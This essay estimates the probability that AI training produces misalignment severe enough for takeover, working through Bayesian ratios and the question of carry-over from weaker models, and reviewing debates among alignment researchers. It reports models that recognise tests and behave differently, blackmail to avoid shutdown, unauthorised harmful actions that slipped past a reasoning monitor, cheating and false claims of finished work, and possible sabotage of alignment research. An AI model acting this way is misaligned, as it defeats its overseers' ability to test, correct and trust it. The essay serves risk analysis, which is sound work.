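All of these ratios assume that models don't recognise tests and behave differently in them. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of safe models and 30 per cent of dangerous ones would pass an audit. Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises three quarters of audits and always passes those. Its overall chance of passing rises to 82.5 per cent. For a forecaster who starts at 50 per cent, the results are then worth much less:

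| | *p* after a pass | *p* after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models never recognise the audit | 25% | 88% |
| They recognise three quarters of audits | 48% | 64% |

If a model can recognize that it is being tested, a pass lowers *p* by about two points instead of 25, and a failure raises it by 14 points instead of 38. Recognition weakens passes more because it gives a dangerous model a way to pass, while safe models still seldom fail.

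In the 2025 blackmail study, The Decoder reports, models misbehaved more when they believed they were not being tested. As a precaution, Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose training data was collected before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models could not have read about the scenario, but they could still have noticed that a story about an affair and an imminent shutdown looked contrived.

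In the break-ins, the models behaved *worse* when they thought the setting was fake. In every simulated run in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning correctly described either the whole setting or the people in it as unreal. The model might have been more careful with real people, so some of the 82 per cent may be weaker evidence than the table suggests.

But a forecaster can't dismiss such failures as harmless play, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing when it was attacking real systems. Anthropic suggests that this error may come from training. Much of a model's training takes place in imitation websites and programs, so it may have learned to assume that nothing is real whenever it is unsure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 again took unauthorised actions on the internet in separate tests by the UK government's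 AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given it access.

Researchers can try to find out what a model has noticed by reading its written reasoning. This worked poorly for Mythos 5. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions during the incident, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions, it flagged about half. The method may become less useful as models improve. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Examining a model's internal activity could help, but in the Mythos 5 incident this gave only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

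Passing a test deserves more weight when researchers have good evidence that the model mistook the test for a real situation. Without that evidence, a forecaster should keep the likelihood ratio for a pass close to one, so that it barely changes the estimate.

### How often present training fails

The ratios of 1.3, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.9 multiply to 0.9, which would move a *p* of 50 per cent to 53. The ratios are rough judgements, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values. If every study were twice as informative, each ratio would be squared, and *p* would still be only 55 per cent. The studies are also not fully independent, since nearly all come from one company and several use the same kind of automated audit. A forecaster who has moved from 50 per cent to 5 or 95 because of these results has probably counted only the results that point one way.

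The record is more informative about existing models. If failure means *some* misalignment, present training failed for all eight models in the simulated security exercise. Each did something severely harmful in at least 12 per cent of its runs.

For misalignment bad enough to lead to a takeover, each trained model counts as one trial, because *p* is how often training goes wrong and even a million conversations with one model show the result of only one training run. Anthropic compared eleven of its models, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Mythos 5.1, for biased reasoning. If a forecaster accepts that none of the eleven would take over if it could, the rule of three gives an upper limit on *p* of 27 per cent. The exact calculation, which is better for so few trials, gives 24 per cent.

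This is an upper limit, not a best guess. Someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would now expect about 8 per cent. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a similarly favourable view of existing models in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), calling most of them "pretty well aligned", but he remains very worried about future ones. The tests do not establish whether the rate would be the same for an AI able to take over.

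The 24 per cent limit rests on assumptions that favour present training. A pessimist might count Opus 4 as a failure because it often chose blackmail to avoid being shut down, and one failure in eleven raises the limit to about 36 per cent. If the tests would reveal a dangerous model only half the time, eleven clean results give a limit of about 48 per cent. The eleven models also share many training methods, so they amount to fewer than eleven independent trials. To lower the limit to 1 per cent from clean results alone, companies would need about 300 independently trained models and tests that never missed a dangerous one.

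## How far lessons from weaker systems carry over

All eleven models that Anthropic compared were too weak to take over. To use their record, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is that the methods that worked on them would also work on an AI that could take over. Carry-over is the degree to which lessons from AI too weak to take over remain true of AI that could. This estimate affects the final value of *p* more than any other step, because the failure rate depends so heavily on whether the methods carry over.

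The simplest calculation treats carry-over as a yes-or-no question and writes *w* for the probability that the lessons carry over:

*p* = *w* × (failure rate if they do) + (1 − *w*) × (failure rate if they do not)

Suppose the failure rate is 5 per cent if lessons carry over, because developers will have found and fixed most problems on weaker systems. If lessons don't carry over, suppose it is 90 per cent, because developers will be relying on methods that no longer work. The table shows the result and two variations.

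| *w* | *p* with rates of 5% and 90% | *p* with rates of 0% and 90% | *p* with rates of 5% and 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.5% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 45% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 81.5% | 81% | 30% |

The third column assumes that developers learn to align weaker AI perfectly. At a *w* of 0.5, perfect alignment of weaker AI lowers *p* by 2.5 percentage points, whereas raising *w* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers it by 17 points. Better results on present models therefore matter mainly if they are also a reason to raise *w*.

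A pessimist also has to defend the 90 per cent figure, because the AI may not want to take over even if old methods stop working. In a later essay on giving AIs safe motivations, Carlsmith points out that flawed training might teach an AI to lie or cheat without making it try to seize the world as soon as it can. The last column applies to someone who would expect failure only a third of the time even without carry-over, and *w* matters much less there.

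Some lessons may hold while others don't. A forecaster can allow for this by adding a middle case. With a 30 per cent chance of full carry-over, a 40 per cent chance of partial carry-over and a 30 per cent chance of none, *p* is 44.5 per cent if the failure rate under partial carry-over is 40 per cent.

### Why safe experiments may teach too little

No safe experiment can show what an AI does when it sees a real chance of taking over, which Yudkowsky thinks is the situation that matters most. He compares this to lending money. An honest borrower will return ten dollars, and so will a thief who hopes to be trusted with a billion. If both return it 99 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is one, and a lender could not tell which of them is the thief even after a hundred more small loans.

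*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* adds a second comparison, with a Greek city whose philosophers watch a boy's behavior to decide whether he would be a trustworthy dictator. The boy knows they are watching and that bigger people will punish him if he misbehaves. His brain will also change before he takes power. A superhuman AI would similarly face a new temptation with a new mind, unlike the borrower in the first comparison, whose mind stays the same as the temptation grows.

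MIRI's edition of Yudkowsky's list of lethalities gives more specific reasons to expect that little will carry over. Developers cannot let an AI try to kill its operators and then correct it, so they must train it in safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour extends to dangerous ones. Greater ability lets the AI act and think in new ways. A problem that developers suppressed in a weaker model may come back in a stronger one.

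Other problems may not appear until late. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. If this problem comes about halfway through the order in which the alignment problems of superintelligence appear, the later half will first appear in AI that may already be deceiving its developers. He places it halfway only because he has no better information, so the argument illustrates the danger without estimating its size.

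Researchers can try to produce the late problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this will be enough only if they foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the superhuman AI. If they had an 80 per cent chance of doing each, they would have a 51 per cent chance of doing all three.

The commenter from the AI Futures Project lists more practical differences. Developers tend to test several improvements separately at small scale, then combine them in one large model and see what it can do. That model may also be able to tell whether it is running a company's real research or a mock-up. The commenter compares this to spacecraft software with a variable that engineers must set to 1 in every test and to 0 when astronauts are aboard. The variable affects much of what the software does, and nobody can read the code.

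An AI might also be honest in every test, so that even a perfect lie detector would find nothing wrong, and then change its mind later. Once many copies are running a research programme together, they may make discoveries every hour and argue constantly about strategy and philosophy, which could shift their goals. The commenter compares this to a car that ran well for a day in the workshop and then has to last ten years in Texas dust and Canadian snow.

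Improving AI gradually helps only if the danger produces some sign that researchers can measure before it becomes fatal. Another commenter imagines physicists who fear that a nuclear bomb of a certain size will ignite the atmosphere, so they first test one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful. Neither test makes the full-sized bomb any safer.

These arguments show that the critical attempt will differ from every experiment, but they don't show that the AI will behave differently. Carlsmith, for example, is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had one. His confidence is justified partly because people have long experience of how friends behave when they could get away with harm. Nobody has comparable experience of AI, which is a good reason to keep *w* well below one, but not to put it close to zero.

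### Why they may teach enough

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is Christiano's reply to the list of lethalities. He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but expects people to learn a lot beforehand by trial and error. Researchers could already study small-scale models of alignment failures, and they had standards for understanding a network's internal workings that they could not yet meet.

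Christiano's most important objection is to the drastic shift Yudkowsky describes from a low level of intelligence to a high one. Christiano sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that would require such a jump, because developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent. A lesson from a weaker system would then have to hold only for a short step before developers could check and update it. He also doubts that an AI could hide its growing abilities for long, since developers constantly train for impressive results and this would weed out systems that held back.

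Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's point that deceptive AI could hide other problems adds little to the total risk, because researchers can study deception in advance. If they never solve it, deception alone is enough to kill them, and if they do, they can go on to study the problems it was hiding. He also compares training to breeding animals. If humans had been carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction, he thinks those traits would quite likely hold across the present range of human behaviour, and might break down only far beyond it.

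He still thinks there is a good chance that AI will deliberately disempower humanity, and that the period between weak and very strong systems could be short. Companies can also build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the science less. A forecaster who agrees might keep *w* the same and raise the 5 per cent, because a lesson that would carry over is no use if developers never learn it. If the 5 per cent became 30, a *w* of 0.5 would give a *p* of 60 per cent.

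Carlsmith gives two reasons why an AI that behaves well in safe conditions might seize power in dangerous ones. It may have been faking good behavior, or it may have been sincere and then changed when it met something new. If developers could rule out faking, he thinks they could study the second possibility much as scientists study anything else.

He illustrates this with an AI that developers can never test on fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. The AI can press a button that would give it more computing power and help it with almost any task, but the developers want it never to do so. They could train it on other people and hold back fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills for testing. If the AI didn't press the button the first time it met each of these groups, there would be no particular reason to expect it to press the button with Dolphins fans. Developers could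 practise on many safe changes of this kind.

The example also shows a weakness of the method, because a real chance to take over may have little in common with any change that is safe to try. Fewer experiments are safe as AI improves, since a more capable AI can find a dangerous opportunity in more situations. An AI that was good enough at manipulation might be unsafe even to talk to.

Carlsmith would make the final step smaller by never increasing an AI's abilities and its opportunities at the same time. Developers would make the AI more capable only while it had no way to take over, test it thoroughly, and then give it more freedom. He compares this to giving a kind person an opportunity to steal, which is less risky than giving them the same opportunity after an untried drug has increased their intelligence.

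Failures that are not fatal can help with the harder problem of faking. A plotting AI may be too clumsy to hide it, or may become desperate and take a risk that exposes it, which gives researchers a real case to study. But, as with Anthropic's checks, retraining the AI until the warning signs stop may only teach it to hide them. Carlsmith is very worried about this step and finds it plausible that people will fail at it.

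### What the 2026 argument settled

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2026 post, Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, restated his view that each level of capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, so there will be critical tries. But he thinks that probability depends heavily on what people have done with less capable AI, including alignment research, strengthening the world's defences and getting as much useful work as possible out of the weaker systems. If the chance of catastrophe at some level were 20 per cent and preparation quadrupled the odds of avoiding it, the chance would fall to about 6 per cent.

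Marks thinks preparation will be more effective if people have plenty of time with the weaker systems and use it well, and if those systems resemble the stronger ones in the ways that matter. He says a forecast that leaves out preparation will be substantially worse, and that Yudkowsky often explains how preparation could fail without answering the best reasons to expect it to work.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the dispute to asking whether a gallery will sell enough paintings to pay the rent. Saying that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer this, because the question is how much. Greenblatt agreed that the dispute is about quantities but said the post contains no argument that would establish how much carries over from weaker AI to stronger AI. Marks gave the same reason for why the post had not changed his mind.

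Yudkowsky offers a lower bound on the change from harmless AI to AI that could kill everyone. He thinks it absurd to suppose that this change will be smaller than the one between NASA's ground tests and a real flight to Mars. That seems right about how much conditions will differ, but *w* depends on whether the differences matter. Another commenter argued from the record of forecasting that people can usually learn something from similar cases, so anyone who predicts a sudden break with the past should have to give a specific reason.

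Both sides therefore accept that there will be a critical attempt and that people will learn something before it. They disagree about whether they will learn enough, and another of Yudkowsky's defenders suggested why. On a view like Yudkowsky's, a single important difference between the weaker systems and the superhuman one is probably fatal. Optimists must think either that an attempt can survive many differences or that each one is unlikely to matter.

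Suppose *n* things change when AI becomes able to take over, and each has an independent probability *d* of making the lessons from weaker systems useless. The lessons then carry over with probability *w* = (1 − *d*)ⁿ. The table assumes ten changes and failure rates of 5 and 90 per cent.

| Chance that each change is fatal to the old lessons | *w* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 13% |
| 5% | 0.60 | 39% |
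| 20% | 0.11 | 81% |

Two people could therefore agree on every item in a list of differences and still disagree completely about *p*. As with any list of requirements, the model underestimates the chance of carry-over if a single trait, such as stable good values, would help an AI cope with most of the changes.

### Relying on AI researchers

A high *w* is more plausible if, as optimists hope, AIs do much of the alignment research, because then no lesson has to carry over all the way from present models to superintelligence. Greenblatt summarises the optimists' reasoning in two cases. If a type of misalignment appears early, researchers can study it in weak systems, though what they learn may not transfer. If it appears late, earlier AIs are still trustworthy and can do a great deal of work on the problem.

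Carlsmith likewise rejects the picture in which developers shape one "seed" AI so well that it stays safe as it grows into a superintelligence. Each generation of AI has to help make the next one safe and refuse to seize power. The first generation can leave later steps to its successors, but each step is another chance to fail.

In his post, Yudkowsky mocks the plan to have AIs help with alignment research. He imagines French officials who propose to kidnap a German infant and have him explain how to defeat Germany once he is old enough to predict what Germany will do but still too young to think of lying. His point is that an AI good enough at research to be useful may already be good enough to deceive the people who rely on it. Christiano replies that usefulness comes in degrees. He expects AIs to help in small ways well before they can double the pace of AI research, and he thinks that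 by then they could greatly speed up alignment research too. He also thinks that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, doubts that this is true of the most important judgements in alignment. It describes a chain in which each generation of AI agents helps to assess whether the next is safe, and the next then helps with the one after it. Agents could sabotage the research, or they could fail to find a solution, though people would at least know about that failure. The paper is mainly concerned with errors that nobody notices.

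In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In alignment, people could discover the error by releasing an AI that takes over.

The paper gives several reasons why errors by AIs doing research may be harder to catch than errors by human researchers. Training for human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AIs also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file whose name reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. And AIs may produce so many studies that nobody can work out which ones share a flaw.

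AI models already misreport their work on hard tasks. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible programming tasks, it tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and in 29 per cent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

One remedy is to train agents on research that people can check, and hope that they are equally reliable on research that people can't. This also depends on carry-over, from easy judgements to hard ones, so anyone who relies on AI researchers to justify a high *w* needs evidence that this kind of generalisation works. The alternative is to split hard judgements into parts that people can check, but according to the paper, there is no good existing method for combining pieces of evidence that may share the same errors.

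Suppose *w* would be 0.4 if humans did the research alone. Reliable AI researchers might raise it to 0.8, while unreliable ones might lower it to 0.2 by persuading people to go ahead when they should not. Using AI researchers raises *w* if the chance that they are reliable is more than one in three. If that chance is 70 per cent, *w* becomes 0.62 and *p* falls from 56 to 37 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show that the plan can reduce *p* even if it is not certain that the AI researchers are reliable.

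In the discussion of his post, Yudkowsky wrote that a data centre full of AI "geniuses" might not be able to align its successor, but that he would count it as a victory if it could stabilise the world and was smart enough to notice that it couldn't align the next system. People would also have to listen to the AIs. In several war games at the AI Futures Project, slightly superhuman AIs told the heads of their companies that they could not reliably align the next models and needed more time, and the company heads overruled them because of competition.

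### Observations that would move *w*

A critic suggested that the difficulty of alignment was an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) worried about whether anyone could test their disagreement before the "mission-critical stage". If simple systems misbehaved, the critic might say that more capable ones would not. Even if that were true, the world might end before those systems arrived.

The most useful test available is whether methods developed on one generation of models can predict how the next will behave. Researchers would have to write down the method and the prediction before training the new model, which should be substantially more capable. The prediction should cover situations unlike those in training.

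Successful predictions will move *w* only slowly. Someone who expects lessons to fail when AI becomes able to take over may still expect them to work between two weak models. Suppose such a prediction has a 90 per cent chance of coming true if lessons will carry over to the critical attempt, and an 80 per cent chance if they won't. For someone who starts with a *w* of 0.5, the results would have these effects:

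| Result | *w* | *p* with rates of 5% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 0.50 | 47.5% |
| One prediction comes true | 0.53 | 45% |
| Five independent predictions come true | 0.64 | 35% |
| One prediction fails | 0.33 | 62% |

A failure changes *w* more than a success does, because lessons that don't carry over to a slightly more capable model are unlikely to carry over to a much more capable one. It would be especially bad news if a problem that developers had trained away kept returning in more capable models, as Yudkowsky predicts in his list, or if serious new problems appeared without any trace in earlier models. Christiano's view would gain support if new problems usually appeared first in mild forms and the same fix worked for several generations of models.

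The 2026 results on alignment training and the break-ins are mixed evidence. A forecaster who has already adjusted *p* for them should not count them again here.

Carlsmith discusses an experiment that would come closer to the missing case by making an AI falsely believe it has a real chance to take over. If this worked reliably, researchers could safely observe whether the AI tries to do so. However, a smart AI might see through the deception, and some opportunities are hard to fake convincingly. Tools that directly alter what a model believes might eventually solve this problem. Good behaviour by an AI that clearly believed the opportunity was real should raise *w* more than any number of ordinary tests.

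*w* should also depend on which critical attempt the forecaster means. The first AIs that could take over by conspiring may closely resemble models that developers have already studied, while a superintelligence several generations later may not. If nobody has made further progress in between, a forecaster might reasonably set *w* at 0.7 for the first AIs and 0.3 for the superintelligence. With failure rates of 5 and 90 per cent, *p* would then be about 31 per cent for the first AIs and 65 per cent for the superintelligence.

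Experiments probably cannot bring *w* to one. Carlsmith suspects that some part of the final step will always be unknown, because new abilities may bring changes that nobody could have studied beforehand. If a forecaster gives such changes a 10 per cent chance and expects them to cause failure 90 per cent of the time, *p* is at least 9 per cent, however well the weaker systems behave.

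## How pessimists and optimists reach their figures

Hardly any of the well-known figures for AI risk are estimates of *p*. Most are for the probability of doom, which also depends on whether and when people build the AI and on whether a misaligned one would win. Readers usually have to work out someone's *p* from the other steps in that person's estimate.

### Soares: too little time

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares puts the chance of doom by 2070 at 77 per cent. He gives 85 per cent to powerful planning AI becoming possible by then, 95 per cent to aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth deploying, and 95 per cent to deployed misaligned systems disempowering humanity. If the AI does arrive by 2070, his chance of doom is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. Doom requires a misaligned AI, so he must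 put the chance that at least one system of that period is misaligned at 90 per cent or more.

In his three-step version, Carlsmith puts the same steps at 65, 35 and 20 per cent. Soares's figures are respectively 1.3, 2.7 and almost five times as high. They disagree least about when AI will arrive and most about what happens once alignment turns out to be hard.

For Soares's argument to work, alignment only has to be "hard enough that we can't pull it off" between the day the first team has a sufficiently capable AI and the day somebody deploys a dangerous one. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to a programmer hoping that new code has no bugs. He also points out that evolution selected humans very strongly for having children, yet they still invented condoms. He accepts that careful training might produce better results than evolution did, but he expects this to take time and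 some mastery of the AI's inner workings.

On this view, *p* depends on how long the work takes compared with how long developers have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work is equally likely to take any length of time from one to eleven years. A company two years ahead of its rivals would have a 10 per cent chance of finishing in time, and a company six years ahead would have a 50 per cent chance.

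Carlsmith replied that he expects years of work on systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to provide relevant data. Alignment research would become more useful as those systems improved, and AI tools would help with it, so developers would not have to do all the work in a pause at the end. He also gives some probability to alignment being easy because AIs "just do what you train them to do". Soares thought in 2021 that the research had not been going well, and that only a huge international effort could make the period of work on similar systems much longer. Their disagreement about difficulty is therefore mostly about how much of what researchers learn from earlier systems will apply to dangerous ones, and how long researchers will have.

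Soares gives 95 per cent for the difficulty of alignment partly because he also expects people under pressure to deploy AI that doesn't even look very safe. In one of his examples, developers who find an AI planning to kill everyone retrain it until the plans stop appearing. Safety researchers warn that this has only hidden the problem, but the developers deploy the AI anyway. In another, a government is already running a stolen copy recklessly, so the developers decide that deploying their own is the lesser risk. Carlsmith thinks the head of a company who saw a literal plan to kill everyone would react much more strongly, though he is less sure about subtler warnings. He adds that overreaction can help, as when people turn against a technology after a small accident.

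Anthropic chose to release the more usable version of Mythos 5, which lacked the training on limits. This is a mild case of what Soares fears, but it is weak support for a figure as high as 95 per cent, because Anthropic's tests had shown only a slight difference between the versions and nobody had seen a plan for murder.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that doom follows if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Barnett and colleagues criticise the book's evidence but still consider it the nearest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom. Harms, of Yudkowsky's institute, explains in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* (2026) that Yudkowsky and Soares consider the title claim "an easy call" but do not think it is easy to predict whether humanity will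 build such an AI soon. The institute's greatest hope is a worldwide ban that gives alignment research time to catch up. Someone who fully accepted the title claim but gave a permanent ban an even chance would put doom at 50 per cent.

Yudkowsky declines to give a probability, partly because his estimates have been so unstable. Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would put the probability of an existential catastrophe at about 99 per cent if someone built a strong superintelligence without a breakthrough in alignment, but says that Yudkowsky does not endorse this number.

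One commenter on Harms's post summarised the case with four headings from *The Problem*, the institute's statement of its argument: AI's abilities will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, and building such an AI would be lethally dangerous. The claim about wrong goals matters most for *p*. The book's online material illustrates it with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to want smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, any of which would get the barn painted. Nobody could tell from the painting which of them it would pursue once it was much smarter.

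Another reader objected that a person could agree with all four headings and still think the title has much more than a 1 per cent chance of being false. For example, if each of the four claims has a 95 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 81 per cent. For that total to reach 99 per cent, each claim would need a chance of about 99.7 per cent. The reader also doubted the last heading, because people who build a house don't kill every ant in the garden. Someone else replied that people kill far more ants than that when they spray a farm or build a dam. This dispute affects the probability of doom but not *p*, because an AI that took over and left some people alive would still count as a failure.

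Harms replies that no one should become as confident as the authors from reading one short book. Their confidence comes from years of looking for a solution and not finding one. But as the sceptical reader pointed out, many researchers who also know of no proposal they trust give much lower figures. One of Yudkowsky's defenders said those researchers are wrong to place their hope in solutions nobody has thought of. But a 99 per cent estimate requires believing that such solutions have at most about a 1 per cent chance of rescuing a failing plan, and a list of failed proposals isn't enough to establish that the chance is so low.

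### Bentham's Bulldog and alignment by default

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, reviewed the book and estimated a 2.6 per cent chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. He listed five things that could prevent this and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

| What could prevent doom | Chance that it does | Chance of doom if nothing later helps |
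|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces aligned AI | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods solve alignment | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a frightening near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Multiplying the second and third rows gives his failure rate of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. These two rows reduce the chance of doom by a factor of 11, while the other three reduce it by a factor of only about 3.5. He puts the chance that people will use AI to cause a similar disaster at about 8 per cent, but keeps that separate.

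His failure rate would be lower if the near miss came from an AI that was still too weak to take over. People would then stop before the first critical attempt, and make that attempt later with an alignment method that worked. If that happened in 60 per cent of the cases where alignment would otherwise fail, *p* would be 3.6 per cent.

The second row is *alignment by default*, the view that developers will get an AI that doesn't try to take over if they continue with roughly their present methods. Bentham's Bulldog reasons that developers start with a model trained on human writing and reward the behaviour they like, so they should end up with an AI they like. He adds that they can punish harmful behaviour directly, and that they can think ahead and train an AI in many different situations, whereas evolution could not prepare humans for birth control. He also argues that if ordinary training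 tended to produce AI that wanted to take over, present models would already have seriously considered takeover in their written reasoning.

Harms thinks no existing AI is aligned, and that most models look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. Training on people's ratings rewards whatever the raters want to hear, so if slaveholders had done the rating, the AI would have learned to defend slavery. Developers can punish a takeover attempt only if it occurs during training, and he doubts that companies simulate takeovers there. In most training tasks, an AI that runs out of time or computing power is more likely to fail, so if lessons from training carry over as well as optimists hope, an AI could also learn a general desire for power and safety.

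He isn't reassured either by the lack of plots to take over in models' written reasoning. Current models consider little beyond the user's request, and thinking about world domination would not have helped them in training. He expects the first such thoughts to sound kind, like a wish to reach more people in order to help them.

Both men therefore expected weak models not to plot, so the absence of plotting so far is poor evidence for either view. The break-ins of 2026 came after this exchange and involved models with more freedom to act. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, as Bentham's Bulldog would have predicted. But Mythos 5's recklessness doesn't fit well with his description of models as "nice and friendly".

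### Counting the same reasons twice

Harms's main objection to the 9 per cent is that the two alignment rows rest on the same reasons. The third row assumes that ordinary training has already failed, yet Bentham's Bulldog supports it partly by saying that developers can shape an AI's drives with rewards and train it in many environments. Harms would merge the rows into one, with a 91 per cent chance of success, to show readers what the two 70 per cent figures amount to.

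The effect can be large even when each figure looks reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70 per cent chance that alignment is easy. Ordinary training works 95 per cent of the time if alignment is easy and 10 per cent if it is hard, while better methods work 90 per cent of the time if it is easy and 30 per cent if it is hard. Before anyone tries them, ordinary training has a 70 per cent chance of working and better methods a 72 per cent chance. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that better methods will work falls to 37 per cent. The chance that both fail is therefore 19 per cent, about twice the result of multiplying their initial failure rates of 30 and 28 per cent.

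In this example, Bentham's Bulldog can keep his 70 per cent estimate for better methods only if he thinks they work about two thirds of the time even when alignment is hard. He may think so, because he expects years in which AI helps with the research. Harms answers that people could not trust such help without a way to check it, and that understanding 90 per cent of an alignment plan is not enough, just as a theorem can be false when 90 per cent of its proof is sound.

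Harms also criticises the 60 per cent estimate for a shutdown. For a shutdown to happen, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then keep the technology banned. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is about one in three. He thinks governments would be more likely to close civilian projects and race one another with their own. This criticism affects the 2.6 per cent estimate for doom, but it affects *p* only if the warning comes before the critical attempt.

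According to Harms, Bentham's Bulldog answered several of these points in conversation and by email. He agreed that earlier models were "not really" nice so much as unable to do much on their own. He said the warning he had in mind might be the first time an AI committed a murder or ran a long-standing criminal enterprise. When Harms objected that an AI could use robots and hired people, Bentham's Bulldog replied that this might not be enough for it to destroy the world.

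A commenter noticed that Bentham's Bulldog seemed to be using RLHF, or training on human ratings, as shorthand for all the usual alignment methods. Harms confirmed this with him and admitted that his own criticism had been too narrow. The commenter also argued that an AI doesn't need a correct theory of all ethics to be safe, and only needs to act well in its job and avoid irreversible mistakes. Harms agreed that an AI need not be perfect, though he would hold it to a higher standard than a person because it might gain much more power. He called Claude "shockingly good at behaving in nice ways", but said that models from other companies had failed more obviously.

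The exchange did not change Bentham's Bulldog's estimate. He was still defending a 2.6 per cent chance of doom in February, in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). He had made one change to his review in January, raising the chance that a superintelligence could defeat humanity from 70 to 80 per cent after learning that an AI could probably run on a personal computer. That raised his total from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent. The decimal places in such figures mean little. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* appeared just over a year after its writer had published a figure of 3.38 per cent.

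His 9 per cent estimate of failure requires him to be confident that lessons from weaker AI will carry over. If the chance of failure is 5 per cent when they do and 90 per cent when they don't, then *w*, the probability that they carry over, has to be 0.95. If the chance of failure without carry-over is only a third, *w* still has to be 0.86. He does expect most lessons from weaker systems to hold, but present models haven't given anyone a strong reason to be that sure.

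### Belrose and Pope's one per cent

Belrose and Pope's 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" gives an even lower figure, about 1 per cent, for what it calls "a tail risk worth considering". Steven Byrnes, a critic, describes this in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* as the risk of human extinction from future AI. In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Belrose added that the figure excludes disasters in which people misuse AI. It is therefore an estimate of doom, and Belrose and Pope could consistently give a higher figure for *p*.

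Belrose expects good AIs to keep rogue ones under control, as good people have mostly done with dangerous people for thousands of years. If they stopped nine out of ten misaligned AIs, a 10 per cent chance of failed alignment would mean a 1 per cent chance of doom. One critic replied that the slave trade and the killing of Native Americans are not signs of adequate control. Belrose also prefers to start from human history, in which no person or group has ever destroyed everyone else, rather than from an even chance of doom. That history is weak evidence about an AI more capable than all of those people.

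The essay extends its argument to superhuman AI on the grounds that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. But for ten generations to have a total failure rate of 1 per cent, each step could fail only about one time in a thousand. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that developers might settle for less, such as safeguards that let them get useful work from an AI they can't fully trust. Those safeguards could fail when the AI began doing work that people could not oversee. The critic also thought that even AI with exactly human abilities might carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophic misalignment by default, because companies would run huge numbers of copies at high speed.

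Pope's most recent public appearance on the subject is in Shapira's *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, which was recorded in October 2023 and released in 2026. In it, he argues that developers had already basically solved alignment. He was speaking before Byrnes answered the essay, so he could not have been responding to the evidence of 2026.

Another optimist in the discussion had lowered their estimate of the chance of doom from about 10 per cent to below 5. A year later, they were slightly more optimistic about the technical problem but put the total at about 20 per cent, because they now included permanent dictatorship and other disasters that they thought they had left out before.

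### Misaligned, but not after total power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives no probability, but he disputes a step that every high estimate of *p* needs. He accepts that AI will probably be misaligned to some degree (an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count), but he doubts that such an AI would want to disempower humanity.

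Even if power would help with almost any goal, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower everyone permanently. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI would seek total power only if it gave far too little weight to the harm this would cause, or wanted something else enough to outweigh that harm.

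Pessimists point to systems that learned the wrong goal. One program lost points for every unwatered tomato it could see, so it put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to open chests with keys, but it began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its experiments. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also argues that theorems about power-seeking, such as those by Alexander Turner and colleagues, don't establish the strong claim either.

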